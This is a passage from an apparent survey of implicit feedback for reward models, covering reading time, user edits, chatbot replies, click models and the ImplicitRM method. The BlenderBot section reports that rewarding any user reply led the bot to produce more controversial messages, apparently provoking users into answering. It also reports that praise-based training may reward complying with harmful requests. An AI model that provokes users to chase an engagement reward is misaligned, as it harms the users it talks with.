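Length groups would have to be very narrow to isolate decision time. For someone who reads 240 words a minute, a difference of 16 words adds 4 seconds of reading time, slightly more than the 3.9 seconds in the earlier example. With eight groups for texts of up to 1,024 tokens, the average group spans far more than 16 words. The MultiPref result is therefore strong evidence against using its annotation times as they stand, but it doesn't show that decision time itself is uninformative.

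### What comparing a rater with themselves removes

A simple model separates the ways in which raters differ. Let $T_{ij}$ be the time that rater $i$ takes over pair $j$, which has $L_j$ words in total:

$$T_{ij}=c_i+\frac{L_j}{s_i}+D_{ij}$$

Here $c_i$ is a fixed number of seconds that the rater spends on every pair, $s_i$ is reading speed in words per second and $D_{ij}$ is decision time. Within-rater comparison subtracts the rater's own average, marked with a bar:

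$$T_{ij}-\bar T_i=\frac{L_j-\bar L_i}{s_i}+D_{ij}-\bar D_i$$

The constant $c_i$ disappears, but the effect of length remains. If a pair is 200 words longer than a rater's average, someone who reads 175 words a minute takes 69 seconds longer than usual, and someone who reads 300 takes 40 seconds longer. A developer who treats slow choices as weak preferences would conclude that both raters, especially the slower reader, have weaker preferences on long pairs.

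Most rater traits affect response times in more than one way. The table applies the model to five traits. Brysbaert documented that people read more slowly in a second language, but the other entries are inferences from how reading works, not effects measured in preference data.

| Trait | What a within-rater comparison can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reading speed | The average gap between slow and fast readers of similar material | The extra time that each added word costs a slow reader |
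| Expertise | A quicker grasp of the question | The expert's ability to reject a long response at its first error |
| Language | A fixed delay in understanding the instructions | Slower reading of every word, especially rare ones |
| Fatigue | A rater who is equally tired throughout | Changes in pace or care during the work |
| Device | A fixed loading delay | Extra scrolling through long responses on a small screen |

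A single correction for length may fail because raters differ in expertise. Suppose a chemist and a layperson compare two 600-word answers about a reaction. The chemist sees a wrong formula in the second sentence of one answer and chooses after 20 seconds. The layperson reads both answers in full and takes five minutes. If the answers were 100 words each, the chemist might still need 20 seconds and the layperson only 50. Length would then have a large effect on the layperson's time but almost none on the chemist's. Researchers could look for this pattern in MultiPref, where people with and without a relevant degree judged the same pairs.

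A developer could estimate each rater's reading speed by fitting a line to that rater's times against the lengths of the pairs. This requires many comparisons from each rater. If long pairs are also harder to decide between, some of the time spent deciding would be counted as reading time.

Comparing decision times only within each rater also discards information about how raters differ in conviction. If a rater feels strongly about every pair, their choices may all be fast, but ranking them against each other still labels half of them as relatively weak. The method of Echenique and colleagues uses those differences between people, so it needs everyone to have the same boundary. A developer has to choose between losing this information and comparing times across raters, which can make haste look like conviction.

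### Pace, fatigue and agreement

Raters differ widely in pace even when the texts are similar in length. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories, each 400 to 600 words long. For every pair, they answered five questions about particular qualities and one about their overall preference. The fastest rater's median time was 108 seconds per pair, and the slowest rater's was 418.

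At 240 words a minute, two 400-word stories take 200 seconds to read, not counting the time needed to give the six answers. So the fastest reader must usually have skimmed or skipped part of the text. If a developer pooled the times across raters, nearly all of that reader's choices would look like strong preferences.

It is hard to say whose pace reflected better judgement. Any two readers chose the same story overall only 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The study found that individual readers were somewhat consistent in how they weighed the different qualities, so they don't seem to have answered at random. But if readers disagree this much, agreement can't be used to check whether a fast choice was confident or careless.

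Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had a better opportunity to compare speed with agreement. Three native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets, and software recorded when they submitted each label. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

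Speed and agreement changed at different times. The typical gap between one label and the next fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth main batch. Annotators sped up most between the first and second batches, while agreement stayed stable. Agreement fell most steeply between the fourth and fifth batches, from 0.82 to 0.64, when the annotators' pace had already levelled off. For individual tweets, the gaps looked almost the same whether all three annotators agreed, two agreed or none did.

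This fits the MultiPref data, where time and agreement were also nearly unrelated. But the tasks are very different, because labelling a tweet doesn't involve choosing between two texts. The gap between labels can also include a break. And agreement measures how similarly people judge a text, not how strongly any one of them feels.

The same study found signs of fatigue that timing each label would not reveal. In later batches, two of the annotators increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret as labelling on autopilot. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three people labelled within a minute of each other, but 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. This comparison can't isolate the effect of timing, because the labels further apart came mostly from the later batches, when the annotators also had exams and deadlines.

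If a developer uses speed to measure preference strength, a rater's gradual increase in pace is a confound. Suppose a rater takes 40 seconds per pair in the first hour and 20 seconds in the third, while their preferences stay equally strong. Within-rater ranking would treat the third hour's preferences as stronger than the first's. If the harder prompts came late, the reward model would learn that people feel strongly about hard prompts. Kaufmann and colleagues list labelling sessions as one possible way to group choices, and ranking choices only against others from the same hour would remove most of this drift.

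### Personal thresholds and very active raters

In *A Study on the Effects of Personalization and Task Information* (2006), White and Kelly found that dwell time worked worse with a personal threshold, although the case for comparing raters with themselves suggests that it too should work better. They used the logs from Kelly and Belkin's study of seven doctoral students.

White and Kelly used 412 web pages to choose the thresholds and another 2,329 for testing. Each threshold was the median time that pages stayed on the screen, and the system treated any page that stayed at least that long as relevant. It then added six terms from those pages to the student's search query and searched again. The researchers compared one threshold for everyone, one for each type of task, one for each student, and one for each combination of student and task.

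After the system had used 20 pages as feedback, the quality of the search results differed from the single-threshold version as follows:

| Threshold | Change in average precision | Change in relevant pages among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| By task | +20% | +44% |
| By student | −26% | −20% |
| By student and task | −8% | −2% |

The personal thresholds ranged from 4 to 49 seconds, so the students had different habits, but using those thresholds made the results worse. White and Kelly suggest that people doing the same kind of task may behave more alike than one person does across several tasks. The students' viewing times for academic research, for example, clustered around 30 seconds. A personal threshold that combines research, shopping and news may suit none of those tasks.

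This doesn't contradict the ResponseRank simulations, which gave each group a fixed speed and didn't vary anything else between tasks. The students, by contrast, moved between tasks that call for different kinds of reading. A developer probably needs to compare each rater's behaviour with that same rater's behaviour on the same kind of task.

The version that combined student and task should have done this, but it had too little data. Where the threshold-setting pages contained no example of a student doing a given task, White and Kelly used that student's general threshold instead. Their averages also covered few search topics, only 11 to 14 each after 20 pages of feedback, and the four versions did not all cover the same ones.

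Unequal contributions made the problem worse. One student supplied 959 of the 2,741 pages, or 35%, and another only 72. If the pages set aside were typical, that student's personal threshold depended on about 11 of them. The weakness of the shared threshold was that it was only 11 seconds, partly because the most active student's median was 4 seconds.

Comparing each decision time with the same rater's other times makes times comparable between raters, but it doesn't correct for how many comparisons each rater contributes. A rater with 900 comparisons still has ninety times as much influence on the reward model as one with 10. If very active raters skim more, or become faster with practice, the model learns mainly from people who read in an unusual way.

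A developer can give every rater the same total weight, but this makes the estimates less precise. Suppose one rater supplies 900 comparisons and ten others supply 10 each. With equal weight per rater, those 1,000 comparisons give about as much precision as 121 equally weighted ones, assuming all are equally noisy and independent. Limiting how many comparisons each rater can make avoids much of this loss, but the developer has to set the limit before collecting the data.

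## Edits and replies

Edits and replies are more informative than reading time or gaze because the person puts something into words. An edit shows exactly which phrase the person changed, and the person may explain in a reply what was wrong. But people don't correct everything they dislike, and how much they correct depends partly on how much text they received.

### Three ways to learn from an edit

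Suppose an assistant drafts an email that begins "Dear Sir or Madam", and the user changes this to "Hi Priya" before sending it. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to train on that record:

- The model learns to write the edited email, as if it were an ideal answer. This is supervised training.
- The edited email becomes the chosen response in a DPO pair, and the draft becomes the rejected one.
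- The amount of editing becomes a cost, and the model learns to write drafts that need less of it.

Misra and colleagues tested the first two with a language model playing the user. The simulated user had fixed tastes, such as bullet points or an informal tone. A thorough version edited each draft for all of its tastes, while a partial version edited for only some of them each time. The measure of editing was the number of words changed, divided by the length of the draft.

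On summaries, the original model had a cost of 0.95. Supervised training reduced this to 0.54 with the thorough user's edits, but only to 0.93 with the partial user's. DPO reduced it to 0.83 with partial edits, perhaps because it doesn't treat a half-finished edit as ideal, but raised it to 1.08 with thorough ones. Combining the two objectives worked much better than either alone, with costs of 0.21 for thorough edits and 0.36 for partial ones. Misra and colleagues analysed training directly on the cost only in theory, because it was hard to implement.

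The choice of method also affects what a model learns about length. If a user corrects five words in a padded 400-word draft, the edited version still has about 400 words. A DPO pair made from the two versions carries little information about length because they are nearly the same length, while supervised training on the edited version teaches the model to write about 400 words.

### Inferring a preference from edits

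The work that Misra and colleagues extend doesn't retrain the model at all. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, use edits to write a description of what the user likes, which then goes into the prompt. Their method, CIPHER, works as follows:

1. When the user asks for a summary or an email, find the most similar earlier requests and the descriptions stored with them.
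2. Have a language model merge those descriptions into one, and write the draft with the merged description in the prompt.
3. Let the user edit the draft, then calculate the edit distance. This is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to get from the draft to the edited text.
4. If the distance is small, store the description again for this request. If it is large, ask the language model for a new description that explains the changes, and store that instead.

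The best version of CIPHER reduced the total edit distance from about 48,300 tokens to 33,000 over 200 summaries, and from about 31,100 to 8,400 over 200 emails. GPT-4 simulated the user. It first checked whether a draft matched the user's tastes and edited only if it didn't, because without this check it edited every draft, even satisfactory ones.

In step 4, CIPHER treats a lack of edits as confirmation that the description was right. That is reasonable for this simulated user, which is supposed to edit every draft that falls short, but real users do so less reliably.

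### How edit counts depend on length

Unlike dwell time, an edit count can work against long answers. Suppose 5% of an assistant's sentences need fixing, and users fix each with one edit. A 10-sentence answer then gets 0.5 edits on average, and a 40-sentence answer gets 2. If errors are independent, the short answer has about a 60% chance of needing no edits, compared with 13% for the long one. A developer who rewards answers with few edits would push the assistant towards short answers, even though its sentences are just as reliable in long ones.

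Dividing by the number of sentences corrects this, since both answers then get 0.05 edits per sentence. But it also rewards padding. Suppose the long answer is the short one plus 30 sentences of correct but useless filler. Both then get 0.5 edits on average, so the padded answer gets 0.0125 edits per sentence, a quarter of the short answer's rate.

This assumes that users leave the filler alone. If they delete it, the edit distance becomes very large, although selecting 30 sentences and pressing a key takes less effort than checking one doubtful figure. The way the developer divides by length matters too. Misra and colleagues divide by the length of the draft. Gao and colleagues use the undivided distance as their main measure, but also report a version divided by the length of the draft or the edited text, whichever is longer. The table applies all three measures to invented cases:

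| What the user does | Edit distance in words | Divided by draft length | Divided by the longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects 5 words in a 100-word draft | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Corrects 5 words in a 400-word draft | 5 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Cuts a 400-word draft to 100 words | 300 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Adds 80 words to a 20-word draft | 80 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

Dividing the number of edits by the draft's length penalises a draft that is too short far more than one that is too long, while dividing by the length of the longer text penalises them about equally. None of these measures reflects how serious an error is. Changing a dose from 10 mg to 100 mg may count as a single edit, the same as replacing "big" with "large".

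### Which drafts people edit

The amount of editing carries information about quality. In *DivEMT* (2022), professional translators corrected the output of two machine translation systems without knowing that there were two. They made fewer changes to Google Translate's output than to mBART-50's in every language tested. However, translators have to deliver a finished text, so they can't abandon a poor draft.

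Users of a writing assistant are most likely to edit a draft that is nearly right, because fixing it takes less time than starting again. If a draft is hopeless, they may close it and write their own email. Gao and colleagues and Misra and colleagues both give an unedited draft the best possible score, which makes sense if the user then uses the text. In a real product, the software records a perfect draft and an abandoned one in the same way unless it checks what the user finally sent.

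Suppose half of one model's drafts are perfect and users abandon the other half, while every draft from a second model needs one small correction. The first model averages zero edits per draft and the second averages one, so the less useful model looks better. Leaving out abandoned drafts doesn't change these averages, because the first model's remaining drafts are all perfect. The developer has to count abandonment separately, as a failure.

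People also leave errors in place because they don't notice them. In Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues' *QE4PE* (2025), 24 professional translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, such as reversed statements and altered numbers. Translators who saw highlights on possible errors corrected 16 to 20% more of the planted errors than those who worked without highlights.

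The highlights also changed how much people edited. The Italian translators altered about 5% of the characters without highlights and 12 to 16% with them. The Dutch translators altered less with highlights, between 9 and 11% compared with 14%. Everyone working in the same language had the same drafts, and quality ratings of the finished translations did not differ as much. With only three translators per language in each condition, personal habits may explain part of these differences. Sarti and colleagues found that the decision to leave a passage unedited was highly subjective.

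Raters' expectations may also affect how much they edit. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) describes a review stage in which people checked translations that others had corrected, with some raw machine output mixed in. The reviewers changed the raw output less than some of the corrected translations. The raw output may have been good, but people who expect a finished text may also check it less carefully.

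The effect of an error that remains after editing depends on the training method. In DPO, the error appears in both responses in the pair, so its effect largely cancels out. In supervised training, it becomes part of the target answer. When the developer penalises the model for edits, the uncorrected error adds no penalty, so training does not discourage it.

Accepted code suggestions can have the same problem, because a programmer usually accepts a suggestion before running it. If a fault appears an hour later and the programmer fixes it in another file, a log of accepted suggestions still records a success.

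### Edited text stays close to the draft

Even a careful editor rarely produces the text they would have written alone. Toral (2019) argues in *Post-editese* that machine output primes translators, so the corrected version keeps traces of that output. This effect is called anchoring.

*StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) tested for anchoring in 24,220 segments of English-to-Hindi machine translation that Amazon's translators had corrected. It compared each corrected version with the old system's draft and a translation by a newer model that the translator had never seen. The corrected version was closer to the old draft in 55% of segments and to the new translation in 24%, with the rest tied. This is strong evidence that the drafts influenced the result, but it doesn't fully isolate anchoring. The old system's wording might have been closer to what a human would write anyway,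 and testing that would require translations written from scratch.

Anchoring matters most when the draft is poor. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared corrections to the output of three translation systems. When translators made the corrections, weaker drafts seemed to lead to weaker finished texts, but experts in language technology corrected the weakest system's output with no apparent loss of quality. Three systems are too few to establish a general rule.

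A developer who trains a new model on old edits can therefore teach it to imitate text that is worse than its own. Dhaipule and colleagues selected edits that improved style and punctuation, where the new model was still weak, and trained it on them in several ways. They measured the share of segments that passed all seven quality checks. Supervised training on the edited texts raised this share by only 1.8 percentage points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4 points, well within the variation between test runs.

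Their own method, StalePO, raised it by 14.9 points. It tends to make both the draft and the edited version less probable, but it lowers the draft's probability more. A separate penalty stops the model from drifting away from its own translations, so the model learns what the editor objected to without copying the editor's version. A language model did the checking, but professional translators found a similar gain of 13.8 points on a smaller sample. Accuracy declined slightly, partly because the model left more short passages untranslated.

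Anchoring also distorts evaluation. Supervised training scored highest and StalePO lowest on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, when the edited texts served as the reference. A developer who chose a model by its similarity to past edits would have picked the wrong model.

### Replies to BlenderBot

Most chatbot users never edit the bot's text, but many reply to it. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tried to learn from these replies in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, using logs from Meta's social chatbot, BlenderBot. The logs contained 3.1 million messages each from the bot and its users.

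For each signal, the researchers labelled a bot message as good or bad according to what the user did next. They trained a classifier to predict this label from the conversation so far. To test a signal, they had BlenderBot write 20 candidate messages and kept the one the classifier scored highest. Crowdworkers compared the selected messages with the original bot's, and a language model checked them for undesirable traits.

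In the table, the net preference is the percentage of comparisons that the new message won minus the percentage that the original won.

| A bot message counts as good if the user's next message | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 19.7 |
| Exists at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.2 |
| Has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 21.9 |
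| Has at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 24.2 |
| Has at least 5 words and isn't negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 21.9 |
| Has at least 5 words and is positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 19.4 |
| Has at least 5 words and expresses joy | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 19.4 |

Only the 20-word and joy signals produced a statistically significant improvement at the 5% level. Rewarding any reply didn't improve the messages, but made more of them controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot may have been provoking users into answering. An angry reply counts as a success under this signal, and if it is long enough, it also counts under the 20-word signal.

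The increases were measured on about 200 messages per signal. If we treat these as independent samples, a rise in controversial messages from 17% to 24.5% would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and the rise in unfriendly messages from 9% to 12.5% could easily be due to chance. The fall in controversial messages under the joy signal, to 8.5%, is better supported. The language model agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 90% of the time, but if only 17% of messages are controversial, a model that labelled none of them controversial would agree 83% of the time.

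The bot also asked for information more often, in 47.5% of messages under the reply signal compared with 32.5% originally. Most of this increase seems to come from the selection procedure rather than from the bot learning to end on a question, because choosing the most probable of the 20 candidates, without any signal from users, raised the figure to 43%.

Longer messages don't explain the raters' preferences. The 5-word signal produced the longest messages, about 23% longer than the original's, yet its advantage was not statistically significant. The joy signal did better with messages slightly shorter than the original's. These were brief social exchanges, so the result may not carry over to requests for long explanations.

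### What a follow-up message means

More recent methods use the content of users' replies. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. A language model classified 26.5% of user messages as renewed attempts with feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise.

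For each renewed attempt, the method has a model rewrite the earlier response using the feedback. It discards the rewrite if a reward model scores it below the original, and otherwise uses the two as a DPO pair. The training also includes a summary of the user's tastes, drawn from past conversations. The summary matters for length because about half of 5,000 users seemed to prefer expansive answers and 36% concise ones. The rewriting prompt tells the model not to make the answer significantly longer.

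This kind of training raised average accuracy on mathematics and other reasoning problems from 26.5% to 31.8%. Simulated users provided the feedback on these problems by pointing out which step of a solution was wrong. For ordinary conversations, Jin and colleagues kept the real users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's responses with new ones from a Llama model, to avoid training on ChatGPT's output. Complaints in the training data were therefore written about ChatGPT's responses but are paired with Llama's.

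It is also hard to tell a complaint from a natural next step. A user who asks "Could you provide more details?" may have found the answer too thin, or interesting enough to continue. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,058 people to note their private reactions while they used a chatbot. Only 2.9% of their messages retried or revised an earlier task, while 57% extended one. Part of the contrast with WildChat may be due to newer models, and part may be due to the categories, because the WildChat study counted clarifications as renewed attempts.

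The private notes show that a follow-up can also hide dissatisfaction. One user in *ThoughtTrace* thought a travel checklist was generic and ignored the conference they were attending, but their next message only asked for a structured breakdown. A classifier given only the conversation could easily classify this user as satisfied and moving on.

Replies may also be biased towards length. People who find an answer too short have a reason to ask for more, while those who find it too long can skim it and say nothing. If so, complaints would overstate the demand for detail. None of these studies measured this.

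### Does training on follow-ups help?

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found mixed results. They had GPT-4o-mini write better answers to real prompts and trained smaller models on them. For prompts that had drawn a complaint, it wrote one set of answers from scratch and another using the complaint. With WildChat data, one of the smaller models, Mistral 7B, scored as follows:

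| Training answers | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts, answered from scratch | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Prompts that drew a complaint, answered from scratch | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Prompts that drew a complaint, answered using it | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved results on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but made them considerably worse on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to guess at unstated wishes, which is harmful when the user has already given full instructions. Errors in finding the complaints may also have contributed. On fully labelled conversations, the researchers' classifier found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it marked as feedback was correct.

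Praise is no safer as a label. In both collections that Liu and colleagues studied, the prompts behind praised responses were slightly more toxic than average, and in the collection drawn from a site for comparing chatbots, they were also of lower quality. Users in both often praised a model for answering a request it should have refused, so a model trained on praised responses may learn to comply with harmful requests.

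Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) respond in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that automatic judges hide the benefit of feedback. They had models revise responses that real users had complained about. A strong model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. A weaker model fixed it in 53% of cases with the complaint and 26% without. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a judge that saw the original question but not the complaint preferred that revision in just 34% of cases for the strong model and 54% for the weaker one.

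The figures for real conversations are uncertain because another language model judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its judgments agreed only weakly with human ones. Agreement was much better on answers the researchers had deliberately corrupted. On those answers, the judge preferred the correct revision in 55% of the strong model's cases and 81% of the weaker one's, so it still missed many real corrections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions of individual answers, not models trained on them, so their results don't contradict the losses on WildBench. But they make it harder to tell how much of those losses came from the training and how much from the judge.

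## Click models and the difference between noticing and liking

People can only react to text they notice. A user who never reaches the fourth paragraph of an answer won't correct an error there, and the log looks the same as if the paragraph had no errors. Researchers first met this problem with search engines, because people click on what they see and mostly look at the top of the results page. They built click models to estimate separately how likely people are to notice a result and how likely they are to want it once they have noticed it.

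### The examination hypothesis

Most click models start from the examination hypothesis, which treats the probability of a click as a product:

$$P(\text{click})=o_k\times r_d$$

Here $o_k$, the propensity, is the probability that a user examines (looks at) position $k$ on the page, and $r_d$ is the probability that document $d$ appeals to a user who has examined it. The goal is to estimate $r_d$, but the search engine observes only clicks.

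| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 |
| Users who examine it | 90% | 40% |
| Examining users who find it appealing | 30% | 50% |
| Clicks in 1,000 searches | 270 | 200 |
| Weight of each click | 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 | 1/0.4 = 2.5 |
| Weighted clicks | 300 | 500 |

Result A can get more clicks than result B because more people look at it, even if B appeals to a larger share of the people who see it. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by dividing each click by the probability that the user examined that position. A click on B then counts for more because it also represents users who would have clicked if they had looked.

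*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) uses these weights to compare possible rankings. It multiplies each weighted click by the result's position in the proposed ranking, adds up the products and selects the ranking with the lowest total. Putting A first gives 300 × 1 + 500 × 2 = 1,300, and putting B first gives 500 × 1 + 300 × 2 = 1,100, so B should come first. With unweighted clicks, the total would be 670 with A first and 740 with B first, so A would stay on top.

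The method is unbiased if the propensities are correct and users have some chance of examining every position. If the developer wrongly believed that 80% of users examine the second position, B would get only 250 weighted clicks and fall below A. Small propensities also make the estimates noisy. If users examine the tenth position in 2% of searches, each click there counts as 50. A result that appeals to half of those users would get about ten clicks in 1,000 searches, for a weighted total of 500. Three more or three fewer clicks by chance would change that total to 650 or 350.

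The cascade model adds that examination depends on the other results. The user reads from the top, clicks the first result that appeals and stops, so

$$P(\text{click on result }k)=r_k\prod_{j<k}(1-r_j)$$

When result A is ranked first and result B second, 70% of users reach B and 35% of all users click it. If a result that appeals to 80% of users replaces A, only 20% reach B and 10% of all users click it. B's clicks fall by more than two-thirds, although its content and position have not changed.

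Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the rankings of a major search engine and compared four explanations of how position affects clicks. The cascade model best explained clicks on the top few results.

### Joachims's experiments with result order

Click logs don't show which results people looked at, so in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of Cornell students as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The first phase, which used Google's ordinary results, produced usable eye recordings from 29 students.

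The second phase produced usable recordings from 16 students. A server between each student and Google controlled the order of the results. One group saw the normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw all the results on the page in reverse order. The researchers asked the students afterwards, and none had suspected anything. Separate judges ranked the results by how promising their summaries looked.

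In the first phase, students looked at the top two results almost equally often, but clicked the first far more. Google might simply have put the better result first. The second phase tested this by comparing cases in which the judges preferred the first result with cases in which they preferred the second:

| Order shown | Result the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
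|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

Even when the second result was better, students who clicked only one of the two usually chose the first. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias because they suspect students trusted Google's ordering. The counts are small, but the difference is statistically significant in both the normal and swapped conditions.

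They also found quality bias, in which people click on worse results when the alternatives are worse. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), a longer article by the same team, reports that the results students clicked had an average rank of 2.10 in the judges' ordering (where 1 is the best) when the page was normal and 2.45 when it was reversed. A click therefore shows that a result looked better than its neighbours, but not that it was good.

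Trust bias and quality bias both complicate the examination hypothesis. Trust bias means that a result's position affects its appeal even after people have looked at it, and quality bias means that its appeal depends on what else is on the page. Weighting clicks to correct only for examination does not remove either bias.

The eye recordings don't fit a strict cascade either. Students who clicked the first result had already looked at the second 57% of the time, and those who clicked the third had looked at the first only 74% of the time. Some of the missing looks are measurement error, since the tracker sometimes missed a look even at the result the student clicked.

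Joachims and colleagues suggest using clicks only to compare results. If someone clicks the third result but not the second, they probably saw both and preferred the third. Preferences inferred this way matched the judges' 81% of the time in the first phase of their study, while the judges agreed with each other 90% of the time. Reversing the order of the search results did not significantly reduce their accuracy.

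The opposite comparison, between a clicked result and the unclicked one just below it, agreed with the judges 84% of the time in the first phase. This figure is misleading because Google had usually put the better result first, so someone who always clicked the first result would still score 62%.

A developer could apply the same reasoning within a single response. Suppose a chatbot suggests five restaurants and the user copies the name of the third. The user probably saw the first two, so the copy is evidence against them, but it provides little evidence about the last two. The developer could also shuffle the suggestions to measure how position affects copying. This would be useful because the workers in Chang and colleagues' study paid most attention to early text.

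Failing to notice something can also explain why people repeat a request. Abualsaud and Smucker's eye-tracking study, *Patterns of Search Result Examination*, found that people who rewrote a query instead of clicking had usually not looked at a relevant result. In *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) placed the best result at different positions and found that people searched longer and succeeded less often when it was low on the page. A chatbot user who rephrases a question may similarly have missed the useful sentence in a long answer, in which case the problem was the sentence's position rather than its absence.

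### How snippet length changes clicks

The closest parallel in search to response length is the length of a snippet, the short extract below each result's title. A longer snippet takes up more of the screen, so people may be more likely to notice it, and it also gives them more reasons to click or not.

Clarke, Agichtein and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Caption Features on Clickthrough Patterns in Web Search*, looked for signs of this in the logs of Microsoft's Windows Live search engine. They collected nearly 5,000 inversions, which are pairs of neighbouring results in which the lower one got more clicks, and compared them with a similar number of pairs in which the upper one got more.

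Among pairs in which one snippet had fewer than 25 characters and the other more than 100, the upper result had the short snippet in 20 of 26 inversions (77%) and 12 of 28 comparison pairs (43%). So results with very short snippets tended to lose clicks to neighbours with long ones.

The evidence is limited, however. It comes from 54 pairs, and the difference would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the 15 features that Clarke and colleagues tested, although an earlier pilot had found the same effect. Twenty-five characters is about four words, so the study compared almost no description with a sentence or two. The snippets were also not randomly assigned, and a page with a very short snippet may have had little useful text.

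Differences in relevance don't explain most inversions. In a separate set of 355 inversions, assessors who read the pages rated the less-clicked upper result as equally relevant in 38% of cases and more relevant in 29%. Clicks also depended on other features of the caption, such as whether the title contained the search terms and how long the web address was. In *Beyond Position Bias*, Yue, Roehrig and Patel found a similar effect on Google, where users favoured results with more attractive titles.

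In experiments, the effect of snippet length depends on the task. In an eye-tracking study, *What are you looking for?* (2007), Cutrell and Guan found that longer snippets helped people who were looking for information but hindered those trying to reach a particular website. According to the survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), Kaisser and colleagues later found that the preferred length also varies with the task.

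The survey also describes a 2017 study by Maxwell and colleagues in which participants preferred longer snippets and thought them more informative, but were no better at identifying relevant documents with them. If the same holds for AI responses, a longer answer could gain approval without helping the user more.

Researchers can change the length of a search snippet without changing the page it previews. *The influence of snippet length on user behavior in mobile web search* (2019), for example, had 31 people search on a phone with snippets of one, three or five lines. A response is itself the thing the user wants, so researchers can't change its length while keeping what the user receives the same.

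### ImplicitRM's four groups

In ImplicitRM's model, a copy requires both liking and a disposition to act. This model has the same form as the examination hypothesis. The disposition to act plays the role that examination plays in search, but it is broader, because a user may read every word of a good joke and have no reason to copy it.

Wang and colleagues treat the four combinations of liking and disposition as groups. When there is no copy, ImplicitRM estimates the probability of each of the three groups that remain possible from the outputs of two small neural networks. One estimates the probability that the user liked the response, $\hat y$, and the other the probability that the user was disposed to act, $\hat t$. Apart from a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the group probabilities are as follows:

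| Group | Probability if there is no copy | Value when $\hat y=0.8$ and $\hat t=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| Liked, disposed to act | 0 | 0% |
| Liked, not disposed to act | $\hat y(1-\hat t)/(1-\hat y\hat t)$ | 75% |
| Disliked, disposed to act | $(1-\hat y)\hat t/(1-\hat y\hat t)$ | 6.25% |
| Disliked, not disposed to act | $(1-\hat y)(1-\hat t)/(1-\hat y\hat t)$ | 18.75% |

In this example, ImplicitRM treats an uncopied response as 75% liked and 25% disliked. A naive model would treat it as entirely disliked.

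Let $w_i$ be the estimated probability that the user liked response $i$, given the record. It equals 1 if there is a copy, and otherwise the value in the second row of the table. The reward model learns by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[w_i\log\hat y_i+(1-w_i)\log(1-\hat y_i)\Big]$$

This is the usual loss for predicting a yes-or-no label, with a probability in place of the label. The network that estimates disposition has a corresponding loss. Training alternates between calculating the group probabilities and updating both networks.

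This objective is unbiased: if the group probabilities are correct, it equals on average the loss a developer would get from knowing who liked what. But the correct probabilities depend on how many of the users who didn't copy a response liked it, which is what the developer is trying to find out. The unbiasedness theorem doesn't show that training will find the correct probabilities.

The method also assumes that liking and disposition to act are unrelated once the prompt and response are fixed. Suppose half the users need the text for a document, and 90% of them like it and 50% are disposed to act. The other half are only curious, and those figures are 30% and 10%. Across all users, 60% like the response and 30% are disposed to act, which would imply a copy rate of 18% if the two were unrelated. The real rate is 24%, because the users who need the text are more likely both to like it and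 to act.

### Results on simulated copying

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with explicit labels, which they converted to yes or no before simulating the copying. The naive baseline treats every uncopied response as disliked. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions of the true labels and 0 for a model that always predicts their average.

| Dataset | Naive baseline | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
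|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.118 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.146 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.554 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

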